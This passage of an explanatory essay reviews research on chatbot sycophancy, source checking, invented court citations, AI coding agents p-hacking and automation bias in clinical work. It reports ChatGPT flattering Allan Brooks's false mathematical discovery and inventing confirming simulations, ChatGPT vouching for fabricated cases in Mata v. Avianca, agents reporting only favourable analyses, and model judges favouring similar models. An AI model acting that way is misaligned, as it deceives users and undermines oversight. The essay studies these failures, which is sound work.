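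The experiment measured the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, people leaning towards generosity give £6 on average without a chatbot, and people leaning against it give £2. If the averages after a conversation are £5 and £3, the gap has narrowed from £4 to £2. In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations. The gap narrowed significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in one.

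The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the person's leaning. With the more sycophantic version, this difference rose to 59 points and people's views converged less. Even then, their views did not end up significantly further apart than those of people who had decided alone.

Sycophancy did push people towards their first leaning, but other things in the conversation had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot's information outweighed its slant. Consistent with this, people who used the ordinary chatbot were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. They were also more confident in their decisions, by a similar amount, even though they had moved away from their first leaning. A rise in confidence after talking to a chatbot is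 therefore not by itself evidence of reinforcement.

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in the field, and 82% wrongly expected the chatbot to drive people further apart in these tasks. However, a leaning towards one investment, recorded with a click a minute earlier, is arguably not much of a belief, and people may give it up far more easily than a theory they have told their friends about. The experiment covers a wide range of decisions, but participants probably cared little about getting most of them right.

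*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) looks at stronger beliefs. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds, answering each person's specific reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later.

In a follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), the same researchers found that the effect disappeared when they told the chatbot to persuade people without using evidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the effect also occurred when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

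These studies show that people will accept contrary evidence from a chatbot, even on subjects they care about. But the researchers had told the chatbot to argue, so the studies don't show that people get such evidence when they ask their own questions. Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against theories that participants were unsure about. Arguing for a theory raised belief in it about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies.

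### Why the experiments point in different directions

Differences in comparison groups explain some of the conflict. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, and Bo and colleagues compared agreement with correction, so neither study can show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. Rathje and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann both included a group that got no advice on the question, and neither found that an ordinary chatbot pushed people further toward the view they already held. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, they found that it reinforced people's original views or pulled people away from them less strongly.

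An ordinary chatbot did badly in the number puzzle, which makes the puzzle look like an exception. But its users' confidence rose only slightly, and the large differences are between that group and people who saw random sets. The puzzle also lacks the opposing arguments that seem to have helped in the decision tasks, where even the slanted chatbot gave about ten arguments against a person's leaning for every sixteen in favour. A set such as 8, 10, 12 contains no argument against "increases by two".

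This suggests that an answer's overall balance matters less than whether it includes anything that could count against the belief. Ruth may well become less sure of her cheese theory if her chatbot describes four trials that support it and one large trial that doesn't. If it describes only the four, her confidence can only rise or stay the same. Nobody has tested this directly by varying the number of contrary points while keeping the supporting ones fixed.

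Experience with chatbots may offer some protection. In the study by Bo and colleagues, sycophancy did less damage to students who used chatbots often. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than others did. However, neither group of researchers assigned people to become frequent users, so frequent users may differ from others in many other ways.

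### Which chatbot people choose

If people prefer whichever chatbot agrees with them, they may get more reinforcement in everyday use than in a randomised experiment, where they don't choose the chatbot. Companies would also have a reason to supply that reinforcement. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated endorsing replies as better, were about 13% more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them, and often described it as "objective" or "fair". Rathje and colleagues found the same pattern in politics, where people saw the affirming chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased.

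In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice the most objective. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people were partly aware of the tradeoff between feeling understood and getting objective advice.

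Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite preference. Their participants rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Both findings can be true if people like agreement only up to a point. Most of the other studies compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that disagreed, but in this study even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market, so companies may already be supplying roughly as much agreement as users want. The purpose of the conversation probably matters too, since someone deciding how to invest has more use for an objection than someone who has just argued with a sister.

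People can't choose well between chatbots if they don't notice when one is sycophantic. Of the 24 students who used both of Bo and colleagues' chatbots, 17 failed to identify the sycophancy. Some noticed that one chatbot had been less helpful but blamed their own questions. They may have been partly right, because the chatbot had agreed with ideas in those questions.

### Allan Brooks and the mathematical discovery

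All of these conversations were short. The best-documented long one was with Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto with no training in mathematics. He gave the full transcript to Hill and Freedman, who reported his story in the New York Times in August 2025, in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*.

In May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. When the conversation moved on to physics, he remarked that the usual approach seemed too flat for a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT praised this as insightful. Over the next three weeks and about 300 hours, he and the chatbot developed the remark into a supposed new branch of mathematics in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT told him that the mathematics could break the encryption that protects payments and communications, and he began writing to government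 agencies and security experts to warn them.

Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and at one point asked whether he sounded delusional. It reassured him each time and also told him that simulations had confirmed the theory. He couldn't judge the mathematics himself, so he relied almost entirely on ChatGPT to check its own claims, and its reassurance was weak evidence that they were true.

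Most of the experts he wrote to didn't answer. He finally described the discovery to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which replied that the chance that it was real was close to zero. When he confronted ChatGPT with this reply, it conceded the point, and he stopped believing in the discovery.

It would be easy to conclude that Gemini was simply the better model. But when the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the original transcript to continue, both carried on in much the same way as ChatGPT had. What seems to have helped Brooks was asking a source that had not read the previous three weeks. (The models in that test date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.)

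Brooks's case shows that a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's commitment to an idea. In the transcript, his messages grew more committed as the chatbot's replies did, over far more turns than in any experiment. The case can't show how often this happens, since reporters wrote about Brooks because his case was extreme. Nor can it separate the chatbot's effect from whatever else was going on in his life that month, because we can't compare what happened with how he would have responded to a less agreeable chatbot.

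Larger collections of chat logs only partly fill this gap. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which users kept talking longer when the chatbot had endorsed a delusion or given it grand significance. The endorsement may have kept them talking, but people already deep in a delusion may both talk longer and give the chatbot more to endorse.

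### How many turns researchers have observed

In most of these experiments, the researchers built in the arrow from belief to answer by instructing the chatbot to agree or disagree.

| Study | Length | From belief to answer | From answer to belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | two new number sets | set by instructions in some groups, not measured for the default chatbot | measured after each set |
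| Rathje and colleagues | one short conversation | mostly set by instructions | measured before and after |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | eight rounds | set by instructions | measured at the end |
| Bo and colleagues | 10 to 15 minutes per program | set by instructions | measured before and after |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | one conversation per decision | measured in an ordinary chatbot | measured against people with no chatbot |
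| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | three rounds | set by instructions to oppose the belief | measured before, after and two months later |
| Allan Brooks | about 300 hours | visible in the transcript | visible in the transcript, with no comparison |

Conlon and Schwardmann come closest to a full test of an ordinary chatbot, but they observed only one pass through the loop and did not study what happened when people asked a second question about the same decision.

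For the cycle to continue, the changed belief must also change what the person asks next, and the evidence on this conflicts. Sharma and colleagues found that people asked far more one-sided questions of a chatbot that agreed with them. Bo and colleagues found no difference between the agreeing chatbot and the correcting one in how many of their students' questions contained a misconception. Fifteen minutes may have been too short for a difference to appear, and with 24 students the study could have detected only a large one.

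## Checking the answer: how flawed support gets through in research, law and science

Ruth never opened the two studies in her chatbot's answer about cheese. If she had, she might have found that one didn't exist, or that wine was more to blame according to the other. Opening a source can interrupt the loop even after a slanted question and a one-sided answer, because someone wrote the source before she asked. How much this helps depends on how often people check and which answers they choose to check.

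### Which sources people open

In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) watched 21 people, mostly doctoral students and researchers, use Google and one of three answer engines, which are search tools that write a reply with numbered links to sources. People opened an average of 3.8 pages per question with Google and 0.8 to 1.3 with the answer engines.

Much of that gap has little to do with checking. Someone who opens none of Google's links may learn almost nothing, while someone using an answer engine already has a reply. A comparison within the answer engines tells us more. The researchers asked people for their opinions on debates such as whether zoos should exist, then had them enter a question that either suited their opinion ("Why should zoos exist?") or opposed it. They opened 0.48 sources on average when the question suited their view and 1.72 when it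 didn't. (The paper's text mixes up some of these averages, so these come from its table.)

This is direct evidence that people check unwelcome AI answers more closely than welcome ones, as Taber and Lodge found with written arguments. But some of the extra clicks may come from curiosity, since people already know the arguments for their own side. The significance tests treat each question as independent, although the same 21 people asked all of them.

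Uneven checking can create a bias even if the chatbot has none. The answer engines cited three sources on average, so people opened about 16% of the sources behind a welcome answer and 57% of those behind an unwelcome one. If invented sources are equally common on both sides, and opening one always reveals that it is fake, people would miss 84% of the invented sources that support their view and 43% of those that oppose it. Ruth would end up with about twice as many false studies on her side as against her.

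People probably check sources less at home than they did in the study by Venkit and colleagues, who encouraged participants to explore the links and think aloud as they worked. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. Many of those searches presumably needed no checking, but a rate that low suggests that people seldom read the sources carefully even when the answer mattered.

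### What a link does and doesn't vouch for

A numbered link suggests that someone has checked the sentence against the source. One participant in the answer-engine study described accepting the link without checking it: "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it."

All 21 participants came across citations that did not support the text beside them. Huang and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues tested four generative search engines in 2023 and found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements. Those products have changed a great deal since, so the figure shouldn't be taken as current.

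An accurate citation can also mislead. Nineteen of the 21 participants complained that answers took from a source only what suited the question. One opened a page and found both pros and cons, but the answer had used only one side. If Ruth opened such a page just to confirm the quoted finding, she would find it and still miss the evidence against her view.

Twelve participants found that sources listed under different numbers had the same or nearly the same content. Counting such duplicates as separate evidence would make a reader too confident. Two independent trials with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would take Ruth from 50% to 69%, but if both links lead to the same trial, she should stop at 60%.

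Huang and colleagues measured selective use of sources on a larger scale, putting 11,000 real Google queries to five systems. For a subset of the queries, they split the answers into single factual statements and used a language model to estimate how well each cited page supported them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used some pages much less than others in the same list. Their coverage was 22 percentage points below average for social media and forum pages, and 14 points below for pages with a negative tone.

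So a list of sources can look more varied than the text above it. But low coverage doesn't mean that a citation is false, and the neglected page may have been repetitive or unreliable. A negative tone also isn't the same as a contrary finding. For example, a page could have a positive tone and still contradict the belief that cheese is harmful.

None of this shows how much a link adds to people's trust, because measuring that would require giving people the same answer with and without links. Sharma and colleagues made a similar comparison, between a chatbot that gave links and one that didn't, and found no noticeable difference in people's attitudes. Interviews support the idea that links reassure people, but that experiment does not.

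### Fluent answers, confident answers and wrong answers

In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) asked 114 people in India and Ireland to research openly LGBTQIA+ politicians using either Google or ChatGPT 3.5. On the first question in India, about members of state assemblies, 24 of the 25 Google users got the right answer, compared with 3 of the 25 ChatGPT users. Some wrong answers contained names ChatGPT had made up.

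In later interviews, people who had used ChatGPT described its answers as convincing, detailed and logical. One said they had not checked because of the numbers and clear language. Others seemed to judge the answers by whether they fitted what they already knew. After ChatGPT wrongly identified a politician as gay, one participant took his long hair and marital problems as supporting evidence.

Few participants verified their answers, even when the researchers invited them to afterwards. During the task they could use only the tool they had been given, so we can't infer anything from their failure to check then. One participant who did check came from the same state as a politician in the answer, thought something was wrong, and googled it. Prior knowledge can prompt a check, and people researching an unfamiliar subject have less of it.

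Jacob and colleagues describe the false information as "proattitudinal", meaning that it suited what participants already believed, but this doesn't fit all of their results. Of the 22 wrong answers to that first question, 16 claimed that India had never elected such a politician, which was unlikely to please a group the researchers describe as sympathetic. The study shows that people accepted false answers from an old model, but it can't show that they accepted welcome ones more readily.

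The interviews also don't distinguish the effect of good writing from that of apparent detail. A proper test of whether people mistake fluency for competence would present the same false claim in polished and clumsy prose. In a related test, Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of a chatbot's replies and found that it made no difference to how people judged a dispute.

The evidence on expressed confidence is better. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence an AI system expressed. Those who used a confident system stayed more confident after they no longer had it.

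Connecting a model to web search may make its answers sound more certain. Huang and colleagues counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", which made up 2.5% of the words from GPT-4o mini without search, 1.5% with search, and 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews. According to the paper's abstract, search preserved confident language, but words such as "always" and "never" also fell, from 1.0% without search to 0.7% with it and 0.5% in AI Overviews, a slightly smaller proportional drop than for tentative words. An answer taken from a good source may also need fewer hedges, and the researchers did not measure whether the answers were right.

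*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) examines what people do with a confidently wrong answer. It uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, which is close to automation bias, defined earlier. The experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

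In the first experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. When people consulted it, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time.

The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. People without a chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right, while those with one got 32% right when its advice was wrong. They consulted it on about 53% of those puzzles. If it affected only people who consulted it, then in roughly 27 of every 100 consultations it misled someone who would otherwise have answered correctly, which is still a large effect for one short reply. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%),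 even though about half of its advice was wrong.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These people rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. Shaw and Nave present this as a reduction in cognitive surrender. But payment and feedback also helped people when they had no chatbot, raising their accuracy from 42% to 64%. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points in the paid group and about 12 in the control group. The figures for working alone come from one puzzle per person, so the difference may be noise, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made wrong advice less harmful.

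Wrong advice can also lead people to answer a question they would otherwise have left open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when people had a financial reason to be accurate.

The people in the puzzle experiments had no theory to defend. But the chatbot's wrong answers matched many people's first intuition, so the situation was a little like a chatbot supporting Ruth's first guess. Shaw and Nave did not record participants' first guesses, so they couldn't test whether people accepted wrong advice more often when it agreed with what they already thought.

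### Invented cases in court filings

When a lawyer cites a court decision that doesn't exist, the court may record the failure to check in a public judgment. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in cases where AI invented material, usually citations. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, with 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal AI vendor Vaquill.

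The total number of cases is still rising, but new ones may be arriving more slowly. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, warns that the database doesn't cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. It therefore can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors.

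An invented case usually begins when someone asks a chatbot for an earlier decision that supports their argument. The chatbot writes text that looks like a citation, with plausible parties, a court and a year, and may add a quotation attributed to the judge. If nobody looks up the case, it goes into the court filing.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Their client was suing an airline over an injury, and they needed to show that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. One of the lawyers asked ChatGPT to argue that it had, then asked for cases in support. According to the court's decision, he couldn't find one of the cases anywhere else. When he asked ChatGPT whether it was real, ChatGPT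 said that it was, and that the other cases were also real and available in the major legal databases. The second lawyer signed the brief without reading the cases because he trusted his colleague.

Lawyers have a duty to look for support for their clients, so the fact that this lawyer asked only for support doesn't necessarily show confirmation bias. He may have failed to check the cases because he didn't know that a chatbot could invent them, and he might have been just as careless with a case that hurt his client.

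Court records can't show whether confirmation bias helps invented cases get into filings, because lawyers choose which cases to cite. A lawyer normally has no reason to build an argument on a case that hurts the client. Nearly every invented case in a filing will therefore support the side that filed it, even if chatbots invent cases for both sides equally often and lawyers check them all equally badly. To detect confirmation bias, researchers would need to see the cases that lawyers discarded and know which cases they had looked up.

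Lack of training is part of the problem. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites an analysis by LawDistrict in which 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. But professionals make the same mistake. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited a case that didn't exist. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search, and two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

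Specialist tools don't remove the need to check either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products that retrieve real documents. Lawyers also have to read the cited decisions, because confirming that a case exists doesn't show whether it is quoted or described accurately. Of the 3,609 errors in LawDistrict's analysis, 53% were invented citations, 26% were misleading descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

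Some flawed documents contain nothing a reader can look up. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a case of grievous bodily harm in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked for a victim statement that would "achieve the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The request would have shaped what went into such a statement even if every sentence in it were true.

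### Statistical analyses that reach a requested result

A request can shape a statistical analysis in the same way. Suppose Ruth uploads her headache diary and asks a chatbot to show that cheese is the cause. The chatbot has to decide whether to count headaches on the following day, whether to include mild ones, and whether to leave out days when she drank wine. Those three yes-or-no choices allow eight different analyses. If cheese has no effect and each analysis had a separate 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one would look statistically significant is

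1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%.

The real figure would be lower, since all eight use much of the same data. But if the chatbot tries all eight and reports only the best one, Ruth can check every line of its code without finding a mistake, so she also needs to see the other seven results.

*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents would search for a result in this way. The researchers gave the agents data from published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The agents generally resisted direct pressure to produce a significant result. But when the researchers asked for the upper end of the plausible estimates, the agents tried many versions of the analysis and reported favourable ones. Whether an agent refuses to cheat may therefore depend on whether its training leads it to treat the wording of the request as cheating.

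The choice of analyst can also affect the conclusion, even without an explicit request. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), Bertran, Fogliato and Wu had AI agents test the same hypotheses on the same data. Changing the model, or the outlook the prompt gave it, changed how often the agents concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. Human teams also disagree when they analyse the same data, but Ruth can rerun an AI analyst in minutes, and keep doing so until she likes the answer.

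In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn that AI could cause scientists to lose track of what they don't understand. A scientist may mistake a model's accurate predictions for an explanation of why something happens. A research team may think it is exploring every reasonable hypothesis when it is exploring only those that AI tools can test. Scientists may also treat a tool as objective although its training data and design reflect particular points of view. Messeri and Crockett fear that science could come to "produce more but understand less". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern that people may not scrutinize AI's output enough when it is presented as an autonomous scientist.

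Messeri and Crockett present an argument without a new experiment. One could object that scientists have always relied on instruments, software and colleagues they couldn't fully check, and that science has benefited greatly from doing so. I expect this objection to hold for a tool whose errors are unrelated to what its user hopes to find.

The coding agents' estimates changed with the request, which makes them harder to trust than a thermometer, whose reading doesn't depend on what the researcher expects.

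### Asking the chatbot again, or asking another one

The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* checked the cases ChatGPT had given him by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. This is a weak test because whatever caused the model to make up a case may also cause it to confirm that case. The made-up citation also remains in the conversation, which the model uses to generate its next answer.

Asking a second model seems safer, and how much safer depends on whether the two models miss the same errors. Suppose an answer contains 100 errors and each model misses 20 of them. If their misses are independent, the second model will also miss 20% of the 20 that got past the first, so 4 errors survive both checks. If they have the same blind spots, all 20 survive. In between, the share that both miss is

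0.04 + 0.16r,

where r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With r = 0.5, 12 errors survive, three times as many as Ruth would expect if she assumed independence.

The same overlap reduces how much a second model's approval should affect her belief. Suppose both models always approve true claims and approve 20% of false ones. The first approval multiplies her odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio, 1/0.2, or 5. A second approval multiplies them by 5 again if the models' errors are independent, but leaves them unchanged if the models have identical blind spots.

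Models do share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

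That 60% isn't the r in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. It also comes from models answering questions, and they may perform differently when checking someone else's answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

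Search tools can bring in different sources. Huang and colleagues found a 25% overlap between the 100 websites that GPT-4o mini with search cited most often and the 100 that appeared most often in ordinary Google results. But Wikipedia ranked first in both lists, so two answers that seem to agree independently may rest on the same article.

The way Ruth asks a question can also lead two models to make the same mistake. If she pastes "Why does aged cheese give me headaches?" into both, both may leave out the trials that found no link, even if their developers trained them very differently. Pasting in an earlier conversation can have the same effect, as it did when reporters gave Gemini part of Allan Brooks's transcript.

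## Deciding with AI advice: automation bias in clinical work

If Ruth saw a doctor about her headaches, the doctor might also consult software before deciding what to do. Medicine is a good field for studying how people use such advice because researchers can choose cases with a known diagnosis, include wrong advice in some of them, and count how often clinicians follow it. They can also count the errors people notice, which court records leave out.

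### From cockpits to clinics

Research on automation bias started in aviation, where Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran a series of experiments for NASA. In *Automation*, Skitka describes one in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge or the map showed an event that required it. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

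Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 among students without it. These were omission errors, in which students missed something because the system did not flag it. Students with the aid also made 3.9 commission errors out of a possible six, in which they followed a wrong instruction that their own instruments contradicted. Only one student in the aided group made no commission errors.

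The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. This gap probably understates the benefit, because the totals add up only if the unaided students got full credit for the six events where the aid gave wrong instructions, and they never saw those instructions. On the 88 ordinary events, the aided students got 94% right and the unaided students 82%.

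In *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) report that most research found decision-support software improved performance, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce.

*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) repeats a widely circulated figure that clinicians follow erroneous advice in about 6% of cases. The figure most likely comes from *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999). In that study, 216 doctors and final-year medical students each listed possible diagnoses for nine difficult cases, first alone and then with one of two diagnostic programs. After using the program, participants dropped the correct diagnosis from their list in 117 consultations (6.0%) and added it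 in 232 (12.0%).

The 6% is a share of all consultations, most of which began without the right diagnosis on the list. Participants lost the right diagnosis in 117 of the 764 consultations that began with it, or 15%, and gained it in 20% of the others. The counts don't show whether the program gave wrong advice in those 117 consultations.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Sánchez considers a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

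| Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Overall, if 70% of suggestions are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is a weighted average. For inexperienced radiologists, it is 0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8, or about 62. Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at the images would have scored 70%. The less experienced radiologists did worse than that, and the most experienced did barely better. They lost points when the suggestion was wrong, but they also gave the wrong category about a fifth of the time when it was right.

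How good would the system have to be before a radiologist stopped adding anything to it? Write a for the radiologist's accuracy with right suggestions, b for accuracy with wrong ones, and r for the share of suggestions that are right. The radiologist's overall accuracy, ar + b(1 − r), equals the system's own accuracy, r, when

r = b/(1 − a + b).

This gives 49% for the inexperienced group and 72% for the very experienced one. Above those levels, radiologists would score lower than the system alone if they kept behaving the same way, but they may treat a better system differently.

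Every case came with a suggestion, right or wrong, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have done without one. Part of the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers could come from right advice helping them rather than wrong advice hurting them. A radiologist can also choose the wrong category without missing a cancer.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when working alone but only 23% with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that experience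 makes anyone immune to automation bias, though both studies suggest that experience helps.

Omission errors also occur in clinical work. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Readers can reasonably take some reassurance from an unmarked image, since a cancer is less likely when a good system finds nothing. But with AI, these readers were evidently missing cancers that they could often find by themselves.

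### Whether the adviser has to be a machine

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether doctors treat advice from AI differently from advice from a colleague. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to an AI system in one half of the experiment and to an experienced radiologist in the other.

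The label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy. Accuracy was much higher when the advice was correct than when it was wrong, by about 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among the other doctors. (The paper prints these as "40.10% better" and "37.53% better", but they fit its other results only as percentage points.) Radiologists rated advice lower in quality when it was labeled as AI, yet their diagnoses followed it just as much. Asking clinicians whether they trust AI is therefore a poor way to predict how they will use it.

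In another experiment Sánchez cites, identical wrong advice also impaired physicians about equally whether it seemed to come from an AI or a human expert. So part of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to rely too much on advice. That fits the experiment on personal disputes, where an AI label lowered people's trust in a reply but not its influence.

Gaube and colleagues also describe some doctors as "susceptible" because they gave a wrong diagnosis whenever the advice was wrong. This was true of 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors, but each doctor saw only two cases with wrong advice. The published figures imply that radiologists got about half of these cases wrong overall, so if all of them had the same even chance of error on each case, a quarter would have got both wrong by luck. For the other doctors, who got 62% wrong, the same calculation gives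 39%. Two cases per doctor are too few to show whether there is a distinct group of gullible doctors.

### Planted errors in language-model advice

Those experiments used short suggestions about images. A language model can also give reasons for a diagnosis, and a doctor may find it harder to check a paragraph of reasoning than a mark on a scan.

Sánchez reviews a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. One group saw the suggestions unmodified. For the other group, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course evidently did not fully protect them from the errors, but it may have helped. The trial had no untrained group to test this.

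Like the mammogram study, the trial compared good advice with bad advice, so it can't show whether the physicians who saw errors did worse than they would have with no model. It is closer to ordinary use than the mammogram study, though, because the physicians decided when to consult the model.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, mainly tested nurses, who get less attention. Of the 68 participants, 59 told a paid survey panel they were nurses and 9 said they were physicians. Each read 21 short invented cases with a diagnosis and recommendation that GPT-4 had drafted, and accepted or rejected the advice. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. After every case, participants learned whether the advice had been right and won or lost points.

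Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. Choudhury and colleagues counted a decision as a rejection if the participant didn't record it within 45 seconds, which happened with 24 wrong recommendations and 26 right ones. Without these cases, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the right ones.

Participants did not simply accept every recommendation. They made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted them all and 52% if they had rejected them all. They also rated their trust about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale when recommendations were wrong. Choudhury and colleagues point to this gap between trust and behaviour, but it may just mean that some participants noticed the errors and others didn't. The averages don't show whether anyone accepted advice they had recognised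 as wrong.

The study is useful because it included nurses, who use decision-support tools in assessment and triage, and found that they still accepted half of the wrong advice even after repeated feedback. However, it did not test the participants' own diagnoses, and nurses often have a different role from the one in these cases.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that underlines behaviours matching the criteria for autism in a child's medical records, then suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each assessed four real cases, two with the software and two without. They were right 57% of the time with it and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

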